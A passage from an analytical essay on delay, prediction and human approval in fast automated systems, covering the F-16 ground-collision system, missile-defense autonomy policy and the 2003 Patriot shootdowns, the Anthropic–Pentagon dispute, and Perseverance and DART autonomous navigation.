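4. If the recovery path is about to touch the ground, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
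5. Once the aircraft is clear, the software returns control to the pilot.

The designers chose the moment of takeover by experiment. Test pilots dived towards the ground at different angles, pulled out when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety. They did not want to pull out with less than about 1.5 seconds to spare. The system therefore waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, when a pilot in control would already have pulled up, so it almost never interrupts deliberate flying. A warning has to sound earlier to give the pilot time to react, when a skilled pilot may still be diving on purpose.

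The design follows three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions. Because avoiding collisions comes last, the system acts only when doing nothing would almost certainly kill the pilot. This is one workable approach for a guardrail on a skidding car or a diving aircraft, where failing to act is itself dangerous, but it requires knowing the last moment at which action can still succeed.

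Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor correctly radioed the student to recover, but the student was still unconscious and less than four seconds from impact. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

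The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*, probably because the two organisations last updated their pages at different times. These counts are more convincing than most claims of lives saved, because the system acts only when the pilot has less than a second left to act. A few cases may still be arguable. The first pilot on the list, for example, pulled harder than the software did and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone.

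Other operators are adopting Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy plans to install it on two of its jets, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit it to its F-16s. Small civil aircraft still rely on warnings. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, write that these aircraft keep hitting the ground at an unacceptable rate even with terrain warnings installed. They propose connecting a similar system to existing autopilots, and a trial version flew 53 times with few needless activations.

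Automatic rescue may also change how people fly. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who trust the system too much will take greater risks, and that the arrowheads could help them judge how close to the ground they can get. A warning can also encourage risk-taking, but a system that pulls the aircraft up gives pilots more reason to depend on it.

### Why delay sets a limit

A car approaching a queue travels a fixed distance while the driver reacts. Other problems are harder because they get worse on their own. Many people can balance a broom upright on one hand, but hardly anyone can balance a pencil, because it falls too fast for the hand to follow.

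Let *x* be how far something has strayed from where it should be, such as the angle of a skidding car. Left alone, it grows at a rate λ, so that

d*x*/d*t* = λ*x*

and it doubles every 0.69/λ seconds. Now let a person push back in proportion to the error, with strength *k*. Because of the delay τ, the push responds to the error as it was τ seconds earlier:

d*x*/d*t* = λ*x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − τ)

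The push has to be stronger than the growth, so *k* must exceed λ. It also can't be too strong, because it answers an old reading and will overshoot. For an error that changes slowly, the old reading is roughly the current one minus the change since then, or *x* − τ d*x*/d*t*. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

(1 − *k*τ) d*x*/d*t* = (λ − *k*)*x*

With *k* greater than λ, the right-hand side pulls the error back towards zero, but only if 1 − *k*τ is positive, which means that *k* must be less than 1/τ. A suitable *k* therefore exists only if λ is less than 1/τ, or in other words if

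λτ < 1

The exact calculation allows a somewhat stronger push when the delay is short, but its upper and lower limits on *k* still meet at λτ = 1. Beyond that point, no push of any strength works. A person who needs 10 seconds to respond can handle a growth rate of up to 0.1 per second, or a doubling time of 6.9 seconds. If the problem doubles faster than that, the person will lose control, however carefully they watch.

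### What a perfect predictor changes

The person in that calculation reacts only to what has already happened. A perfect predictor warns of every foreseeable disturbance, so a pilot can set the controls for a known crosswind before reaching it. It can also predict how large the current error will be when a new correction takes effect, accounting for earlier corrections that haven't taken effect yet. If λτ is 3, an error of 1 will have grown to about 20 by then, so the person orders a correction of 20, which removes the error if nothing unexpected happens in the meantime.

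This removes the limit at λτ = 1 as long as there are no surprises. But even a perfect predictor can't foresee what the available information doesn't determine. It may correctly give a 30 per cent chance of a gust in the next few seconds without being able to tell whether the gust will come. Suppose such shocks arrive continually and independently, with their strength σ defined so that the shocks in a short interval d*t* have variance σ² d*t*. (Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean.) The best possible control then leaves an error that can be calculated as follows.

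1. Shocks that arrived *a* seconds ago have since grown by a factor of e^(λ*a*). Their variance has grown by the square of that factor and is now σ² e^(2λ*a*) d*t*.
2. The person can, at best, have cancelled every shock older than the delay τ. No correction for a more recent shock can have taken effect yet.
3. Independent shocks add their variances, so the remaining error is the sum over all ages from 0 to τ.

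Variance = ∫₀^τ σ² e^(2λ*a*) d*a* = σ²(e^(2λτ) − 1)/(2λ)

The table gives this variance in units of σ²/(2λ), and its square root as the typical size of the error.

| λτ | Growth of a shock during the delay | Unavoidable variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 20 times | 402 | 20 |

Whether an error of this size matters depends on how much room the vehicle has. Suppose it can stray 10 units before leaving the road, and the shocks are normally distributed. At λτ = 0.1, it practically never strays that far. At λτ = 1, it is off the road about 0.01 per cent of the time. At λτ = 3, it is off the road 62 per cent of the time, even though the predictor is perfect and the person follows every instruction exactly.

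Better prediction makes shocks smaller by making some surprises foreseeable, but the gain is modest compared with the effect of delay. Halving the size of the shocks gives the person at most one more doubling time to respond for the same error. If a problem doubles every second, and a machine responds in 0.1 seconds and a person in 10, the person would need a predictor that made shocks about 2,650 times smaller to match the machine. That may be possible in a calm, well-understood process, in which case advice is enough, but not on a road where nobody knows what the other drivers will do next.

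The calculation overestimates how well a person would do. It assumes that corrections can be as large as necessary, whereas brakes and rudders have limits, and that the delay is always the same, whereas people get distracted or, like the student pilot, pass out.

### Speed does not require generality

In many kinds of emergency, a person acting on advice is too slow, however good the advice. This doesn't show that we need general AI agents, though people sometimes take it that way. The formula contains only the growth rate, the delay and the size of the shocks, not how many kinds of task the system can perform. A short delay requires a system that acts without waiting for a person, and in both cars and aircraft a narrow controller has been enough.

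The FAA VAIL Project's introduction to ground collision avoidance divides the system into two parts. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain, and a controller flies the recovery when the monitor triggers it. The monitor is effectively a predictor. The six earlier warning systems also relied on prediction, and the important addition was a controller with one manoeuvre.

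Bengio and colleagues list three ways to make an AI less dangerous: limit its knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, and limit how far ahead it can plan. The ground collision system has all three limits, since its knowledge covers only terrain and flight, it can perform one manoeuvre, and it plans no further than getting the aircraft clear of the ground. These limits also make it easier to test. Shapiro reports that the developers flew 103 test flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Such a record is strong evidence of reliability for a system that always does the same thing, but much weaker evidence for a general agent, which might do something new on the next flight.

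A general agent would add little in that last second. It could work out why the pilot had passed out or call an ambulance, but both can wait until the aircraft is climbing, when people on the ground can do them.

### When nobody can list the right response

The aircraft case is unusually easy in one respect, because pulling up is almost always the right response to approaching ground. A loaded transport aircraft, however, may be unable to climb over a mountain and may have to turn away. Avoiding other aircraft is harder. The Air Force's companion system for mid-air collisions has nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down and holding course, and the two aircraft exchange signals to agree on a pair of manoeuvres. The ground and mid-air systems can also conflict. A pull-up that avoids a hill may lead into another aircraft, so Burns's team had to work out which command should take priority.

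Cars show a similar pattern. Automatic braking prevents about half of crashes into the vehicle ahead, where braking is nearly always right. In the January 2025 PARTS study, it reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. Lane warnings alone reduced crashes in which cars ran off the road by 2 per cent, which could be chance, and warnings with automatic steering reduced them by 5 per cent. Automatic braking also works less well in the dark, on curves and when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle. Narrow controllers therefore do much worse outside the standard case. Crash records can't show how much of this comes from poor sensing, which a trustworthy predictor would improve, and how much from having too few responses to choose from.

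However, engineers only have to fix the set of controls in advance, not every response. A program like the one that chose the car's route to the station can then test thousands of combinations of steering and braking and pick the safest. Suppose a damaged aircraft no longer responds normally, and the standard recovery would roll it over. Nobody has planned for this damage, but the program can still try combinations of rudder, flaps and engine power on the predictor and find one that keeps the aircraft level. Even if the predictor's knowledge is very broad, the system as a whole is still a narrow controller, because it can only move the aircraft's controls for a few seconds, towards one fixed goal.

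This is less reassuring than a single tested manoeuvre because nobody can test every combination, so safety depends on the predictor in a way that the ground collision system's does not. If the damage is very unusual, an honest predictor may give nearly the same odds for every option, and the program will then choose almost at random. Still, a pilot with the same information and three seconds to act would do no better.

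Often the machine only has to keep things safe until a person can take over. After Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft, the pilot may still be ill or lost, but the aircraft will stay safe for minutes, which gives the pilot time to deal with the rest. Similarly, a circuit breaker cuts the power at once when there is an electrical fault and leaves an engineer to find the cause. In terms of the formula, the controller stops the growth, and the remaining problem is slow enough for a person to handle with advice. The holding state may cause harm of its own, as cutting the power to a hospital does, and the designer has to weigh that harm in advance.

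The argument for narrow controllers fails only if the problem grows too fast for a person to handle, there is no safe state in which to hold it, and the right response involves actions too varied for a set of controls fixed in advance. Collisions rarely meet the last condition, because a vehicle can only speed up, slow down or turn. Delay is a problem for other reasons in weapons that fire without a person's approval and in spacecraft whose signals take minutes to reach Earth. Collision avoidance also has an advantage over weapons, because an opponent could study a weapon's fixed response and learn to get round it, while a manoeuvre that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground will work as well in twenty years as it does today.

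## Missile defense: human approval under time pressure

A missile defense system that fires by mistake can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, whereas a system that wrongly pulls an aircraft away from a hillside does little harm. Armed forces therefore have good reason to want a person to approve each shot. But firing too late can kill the people the system protects, so opponents have good reason to build missiles that leave no time for approval.

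### From detection to firing

Soldiers call the steps from spotting a target to destroying it the kill chain. CNAS, a Washington think tank, also calls them the "detect-to-engage" sequence (CNAS 2021). In a short-range defensive system, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Detect: the radar picks up an object and follows it long enough to establish its course and speed.
2. Classify: the computer compares the object's speed, height and path with stored profiles of missiles and aircraft. It also sends a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically.
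3. Assign: the computer works out what the object threatens and pairs it with an interceptor.
4. Fire: an operator approves the shot or the machine fires by itself, and the radar checks whether the target is gone.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a ship's radar stands 16 metres above the water and a missile flies 4 metres above the waves. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 4.12 × (√16 + √4) ≈ 25 kilometres away. Suppose also that the first three steps take 9 seconds, the ship's interceptors average 600 metres a second, and they have to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres out to keep the wreckage off the ship.

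An interceptor needs 3.3 seconds to fly 2 kilometres. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in that time, so to hit it 2 kilometres away, the ship must launch while the missile is still 5 kilometres away, 22 seconds after it came into view. The machine uses 9 of those seconds, which leaves a person 13 to approve the shot.

A captain would also like time for a second shot in case the first misses. If the radar needs 2 seconds to detect whether the first interceptor hit, that interceptor has to meet the missile 6.8 kilometres from the ship. The ship must then launch it when the missile is 17 kilometres away, 9 seconds after the missile came into view, when the machine has only just finished its own work.

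| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From coming into view to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Left for a person to approve a single shot | 64 s | 13 s |
| Left for a person if the ship keeps time for a second shot | 56 s | 0 s |

If the interceptors miss, the last defence is a close-in gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which fires thousands of rounds a minute at short range. At 2 kilometres, the slower missile is 7 seconds from the ship and the faster one 2 seconds, so the crew has to approve firing beforehand by switching the gun to automatic. The gun's own radar and computer then aim and fire it.

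A larger attack leaves less time to decide on each missile, as do faster missiles. If an officer needs 10 seconds for each target, 64 seconds is enough for only six of the slower missiles, but an attacker can send eight.

### The rule for urgent defence

US policy calls these cases "time-critical or saturation attacks", a phrase from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects targets and an operator can watch and stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes once the weapon is active.

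The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a commander meets that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Even officers have believed that the directive requires a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes and corrects a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said so in 2021.

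The main safeguard for autonomous weapons is a special review, in which three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that attack objects rather than people, for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems must be protecting an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board, such as a ship. The directive also exempts systems that defend deployed drones and unmanned vessels. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

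The directive also requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator. A person thus approves a type of shot in advance, for a certain place and period, instead of approving each shot. This makes a human decision possible even when there are only a few seconds to respond.

The wording may soon change or may already have changed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026. It was unclear in early December whether the department had issued a new version.

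### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three crew members.

In March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification system and got no answer, probably because its power supply had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

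The crew had a minute but almost no independent information to check. The board found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. It also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

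In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). A battalion headquarters told its batteries to ready their launchers. One battery's system was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered a shot.

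In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a war in which the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

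### Which errors a predictor would have prevented

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a label on a screen. A trustworthy predictor would have given them the probability that the object was a missile, which could have been low. Suppose 1,000 fast, descending objects pass near a battery, one a hostile missile and the rest friendly aircraft. If the computer correctly labels 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly labels 0.5 per cent of aircraft as missiles, it will raise about six alarms, five of them for aircraft. The screen shows a missile each time, but a calibrated predictor would put the chance of a missile at about 17 per cent.

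That figure alone does not tell the crew what to do. If the missile would kill ten people at the battery and the aircraft carries two, firing minimizes expected deaths whenever the probability of a missile is above one in six. The predictor's honest answer is almost exactly at that threshold, and someone has to decide whether expected deaths are the right standard. But the crew could also have asked how much they would learn by waiting ten seconds. Since the flight path was about to rule out a missile, a good predictor would have predicted a much clearer answer soon.

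A predictor would probably have prevented the error that killed the Tornado's crew, even with the communications equipment missing, because it could have taken into account how rare hostile missiles were. It would have helped less with the F/A-18. Better classification would have helped there too, but the immediate cause of the shot was that the order from headquarters affected a battery in automatic mode in a way headquarters did not intend. A predictor could have explained that effect if asked, but people with seconds to act seldom ask about the consequences of an order they think they understand.

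People can also misread correct information. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while members of the crew reported it as descending to attack.

In missile defense, a predictor is most useful before the shooting starts. Suppose a commander wants to leave a battery on automatic for a night when 200 friendly aircraft will pass. If the system mistakes 0.5 per cent of them for missiles, the chance that it will fire on at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A stricter rule that mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 cuts the chance to 2 per cent, though it may let more missiles through. The commander has hours to compare such rules, ask the predictor about unusual cases and move the flight routes. A person still acts on the predictor's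 advice, but does so before the emergency.

Authorizing fire in advance can fail too. The British board also criticised the rules of engagement, which allowed a crew to fire in self-defence at anything the computer had labelled an anti-radiation missile. Officers had written those rules without time pressure, but had not allowed enough for a wrong label.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

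In 2026 an argument about missile defence, where decisions may have to be made in seconds, became part of a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

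Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use Claude to stop a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December and describes the missiles as hypersonic. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) dates it to January and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. In both accounts, officials say Amodei told the Pentagon to contact the company during the attack. Anthropic calls this "patently false" and says every version of the contract it proposed allowed missile defense.

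Whichever side is right, Anthropic could not have delayed an intercept. According to the court, both sides accept that the restrictions were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model. The practical question was what the contract would permit officers to build before an attack.

On a podcast in March, Michael explained his reasons with the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to hit, and that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would take place in space. He told Pirate Wires that AI might also distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose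 which weapon to use.

Ninety seconds is longer than the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. It is enough time for a person to press a button but probably not to check whether the machine is right, so human approval would add little unless the operator had information that the machine lacked. Michael's argument is strong on that point, but his claim of low risk is weaker, because a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much like a missile in its first minutes. A predictor and a narrow controller can together do the jobs he describes, which are to classify an object, choose a weapon and fire.

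In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He did not insist that a person must approve every shot. A trustworthy predictor would largely meet his objection about reliability, but not his other objection, that autonomous weapons lack the judgement of trained troops and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist.

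The two sides were closest on missile defense. By Michael's account, Anthropic offered an exception for the hypersonic missile, then another for drone swarms. He rejected the whole approach, saying that "exceptions doesn't work" and that he couldn't "predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. The government then barred federal agencies from using Claude and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The California court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, but Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September a federal appeals court upheld the ban on military contracts.

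### A small exception or a growing one

Some people think defence needs machines to act by themselves only in a few situations, which people can authorize in advance. The record of older weapons supports this view. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for strict limits on autonomous weapons, accepts in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) that most systems that fire on sensor data have been defensive, often fixed in place near their operators, with a set list of target types. By 2015 at least 30 countries had supervised systems of this kind, which had largely stayed within those bounds.

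Armed forces have also kept human approval where they have time for it. TechSpot reports that the US Marine Corps has chosen a robotic anti-drone gun turret that finds, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then waits for an operator's permission to fire. During the dispute with Anthropic, a senior defence official told reporters that a person remains in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the Pentagon was not considering any change. The time available to answer a nuclear attack is also short, so urgency alone has not always led armed forces to give up human approval.

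Other people expect each exception to widen, and the directive's history gives them some evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense wrote the exception in 2012 to cover fixed defence of manned installations and defence on board manned platforms. The 2023 version adds networked defence, where the weapon can be away from the place it protects, and the defence of drones and unmanned vessels. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal robot dog. The change is modest, since the weapon must still have a supervisor and attack only objects.

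Golden Dome, the planned national shield, would go much further. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) describes defences on land, at sea and in space against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, aircraft and drones, launched from anywhere by any adversary. An orbiting interceptor that protects a city is hard to describe as local defence, so an autonomous one would probably need the full senior review under the 2023 wording. The forces are also organising for wider use of autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. Sari (2026), writing about the law of autonomous weapons, expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of target and place.

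The pressure comes from the attacker, who chooses the speed and number of missiles. In the ship example, tripling the missile's speed cuts the time for approval from 64 seconds to 13. An attacker can also exploit the defender's rules. If a system holds fire on anything that flies like an airliner, the attacker has a reason to build a missile that flies like one. The defender must then let some missiles through or accept more mistaken shots. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists decoys, spoofing and unexpected battlefield situations among the causes of failure. An honest predictor would report that it could no longer tell missiles from airliners, which would be useful information, but the defender would still have to decide whether to fire.

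The evidence favours the view that the exception will grow, at least for weapons that attack machines, with more narrow controllers, each covering a larger area. A shield with 20 interceptors and 10 incoming missiles has 10²⁰ ways to assign the interceptors to the missiles. A program can still search for a good assignment because every option sends a known interceptor at a known object. Inventing a response to a new kind of missile is a broader task, but engineers with a predictor can do it between attacks, provided the attacker does not change methods faster than they can redesign the system.

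Human approval is also harder when communications fail. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because US forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. A weapon might then fire hours after the commander's last decision, and the longer the gap, the more the commander has to foresee.

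## Mars rovers and deep-space probes: acting far from any human

Spacecraft operators have to predict what their machines will encounter, because a radio signal takes minutes to reach another planet. If long physical operations need AI agents, that need should show up in space first.

### Signal delay and the daily plan

Mars is about 55 million kilometres from Earth at its nearest and about 401 million at its farthest. Radio signals travel 299,792 kilometres a second, so the one-way time is

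- nearest: 55,000,000 / 299,792 ≈ 183 seconds, or 3 minutes
- farthest: 401,000,000 / 299,792 ≈ 1,338 seconds, or 22 minutes

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes 12.5 minutes each way. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* puts a round trip at about 25 minutes.

Perseverance, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2021, has a top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, so it can cover 63 metres during a 25-minute round-trip signal delay. If a driver on Earth saw a rock 20 metres ahead of the rover and ordered a stop, the order would arrive too late. The driver could move the rover a few metres at a time and wait for new pictures, but a four-hour drive would allow only nine such exchanges.

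In practice, Perseverance's operators get about one chance per sol, or Martian day, to send it new commands. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes the constraints. The rover generally has to stand still to communicate. Its motors need to warm up in the morning and a low Sun dazzles its cameras, so in that campaign the team never planned more than 4.25 hours of driving in a sol. The team on Earth needs a shift to study the latest data and write the next plan, and sometimes the data arrive after the shift has ended. They therefore send a day's commands at once, or three days' worth before a weekend.

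A parked rover stays where it is, so a day's delay does no harm, though it would be far too long for a skidding car. The growth rate in the delay limit for collision avoidance is close to zero for the rover, so people can take as long as they like to respond.

### How Perseverance drives

Rankin and colleagues describe how planners on Earth and the rover's navigation software, AutoNav, divide the work.

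1. Well ahead of a journey, planners and scientists draw a route on images taken from orbit, in which each pixel covers 30 to 60 centimetres. For a trip to an ancient river delta in 2022, they chose a 4.8-kilometre detour over a direct line of 2.4 kilometres, because the direct line crossed sand and rock that would have slowed AutoNav down.
2. On each planning day, an analyst checks the data from the last drive and decides whether the rover is fit to move.
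3. Planners choose the exact path for up to the first 30 metres, using a 3D model built from the rover's own photographs.
4. Beyond that, they set waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart and mark zones that the rover must stay inside or keep out of. AutoNav recognises only the shape of the ground, so people have to mark dangers such as sand traps.
5. AutoNav photographs the ground about once a metre, maps it, and picks a path to the next waypoint that avoids rocks and forbidden zones.
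6. If AutoNav finds no safe path, the rover stops. Otherwise it drives until its time runs out, then sends back its position and new photographs.

AutoNav is a narrow controller. It decides how to get round a rock, and people decide where the rover is going and why.

NASA (2026) announced in October that Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives the total as 45.22 kilometres, more than 90 per cent of it using AutoNav, compared with about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

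That figure overstates how much Perseverance steers itself. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the distance driven up to December 2025 by driving mode. AutoNav was free to choose a path round obstacles for 75 per cent of it, and the rover followed the path sent from Earth for 23 per cent. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoNav served to "execute or evaluate" 90 per cent of the distance, so the higher figure probably includes stretches where the software only checked the ground.

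The farthest Perseverance has driven without people reviewing its progress is 699.9 metres, over three sols in 2022. Planners still added waypoints each day, but without knowing where the rover had got to. The main limit on such drives was the growing error in the rover's estimate of its position. On another drive that spring, it stopped at a narrow gap between two craters because its position had become too uncertain to ensure that it would avoid the forbidden zones around them. The planners had expected this and resolved it with new photographs.

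That limit has now largely gone. *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, describes software that matches the rover's photographs to an orbital map. The software finds the rover's position to within 25 centimetres in about two minutes. JPL says people can now command drives of potentially unlimited length. The rover's job remains just as narrow, since the destination and the map still come from Earth.

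### Two drives planned by an AI model

In December 2025 JPL also tried handing part of the planners' work to AI. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives whose waypoints came from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, it built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

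Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

People contributed to the route, although JPL says the AI created it without input from human route planners. Anthropic reports that the rover's drivers made minor changes. They divided the route more finely at one narrow corridor, where photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that the drivers also set the first stretch of the second drive, and that AutoNav could choose paths only inside boxes marked on the map.

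On both drives, a machine gave advice, people approved it, and a narrow controller carried it out. Anthropic describes one correction to the plan, which was needed because data was missing. More freedom to act would not have supplied that data. Two drives are little evidence of how often such a plan would fail, and a failure can be permanent. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. A trustworthy predictor would help by giving the odds of getting stuck on each candidate route. The engineers estimate that Claude will halve route-planning time, which would save labour on a task people had already been doing for 28 years.

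### The last four hours of DART

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, to test whether an impact could change its orbit around a larger asteroid, Didymos. People on Earth had steered DART for ten months, but NASA reports that it guided itself over the final 90,000 kilometres, at about 22,530 kilometres an hour.

*SMART Nav*, an article Rehm wrote before the impact for the Johns Hopkins laboratory that developed the guidance software, describes the software's task. About once a second, it had to find the bright blobs in the camera image, locate their centres and choose the smaller asteroid. It then had to predict how far off course the spacecraft was and decide whether a correction was worth the fuel.

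Steering DART from the ground was unworkable because its target came into view so late and its thrusters were so weak. The signal delay alone did not rule it out. A round trip took about 1.5 minutes, in which DART covered some 560 kilometres, but the spacecraft had four hours to steer itself, and the team could have taken over until the last half hour. The camera could not pick out Dimorphos until about an hour before impact, and then only as a faint smudge. DART could accelerate sideways at only a ten-thousandth of Earth's gravity, and it had to stop manoeuvring about 150 seconds before impact so that its last photographs would be sharp.

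Suppose the thrusters start *T* seconds before impact and fire until that cut-off. While they fire, for *d* = *T* − 150 seconds, the spacecraft moves sideways by ½*ad*². It then keeps its sideways speed, *ad*, for the remaining 150 seconds. The total shift is

½*ad*² + 150*ad* = ½*a*(*T*² − 150²)

With ten minutes left before impact, an immediate correction can move the impact point by 165 metres, about the width of the asteroid. Waiting 1.5 minutes for signals reduces that to 116 metres. If people also take five minutes to agree on what the picture shows, 3.5 minutes remain and a correction can move the impact point by only 11 metres. The spacecraft would then miss because of an error that its onboard software could have corrected.

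DART's software was a narrow controller with one goal and one kind of action, but it did not work from a list of stock responses. Nobody knew what Dimorphos looked like, so engineers ran between 10,000 and 20,000 simulations with asteroids shaped like potatoes, dog bones and rubber ducks. DART often missed in early runs, for example because a shadow could make Didymos look like two objects. The final version could deal with an asteroid nobody had seen, because the right response to any shape was to steer towards the middle of the smaller object.

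### Duration, absence and surprise

Long-horizon physical operation combines three difficulties: the work takes a long time, no human is there, and unforeseen things happen. Perseverance has faced all three, and they have had different effects.

Length alone has not stopped these missions. Perseverance has worked for more than five years, and Opportunity lasted almost 15. People work in shifts, and newcomers replace those who leave, though not always easily. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, cutting it by 53 per cent. They also report that wildfires near the laboratory halted operations for twelve days, while the rover waited. A predictor trained on the mission's records could replace some of the lost experience.

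Where no people are present, a machine has to do the physical work, but people can still direct it while they are in contact. Without contact, they have to decide everything beforehand or leave the machine in a safe state. When Mars passed behind the Sun around the turn of 2026 and disrupted radio links, Perseverance stayed parked for about a month, according to IFLScience. Distance rules out human control only when an action cannot wait for instructions, as in DART's final approach to its target asteroid.

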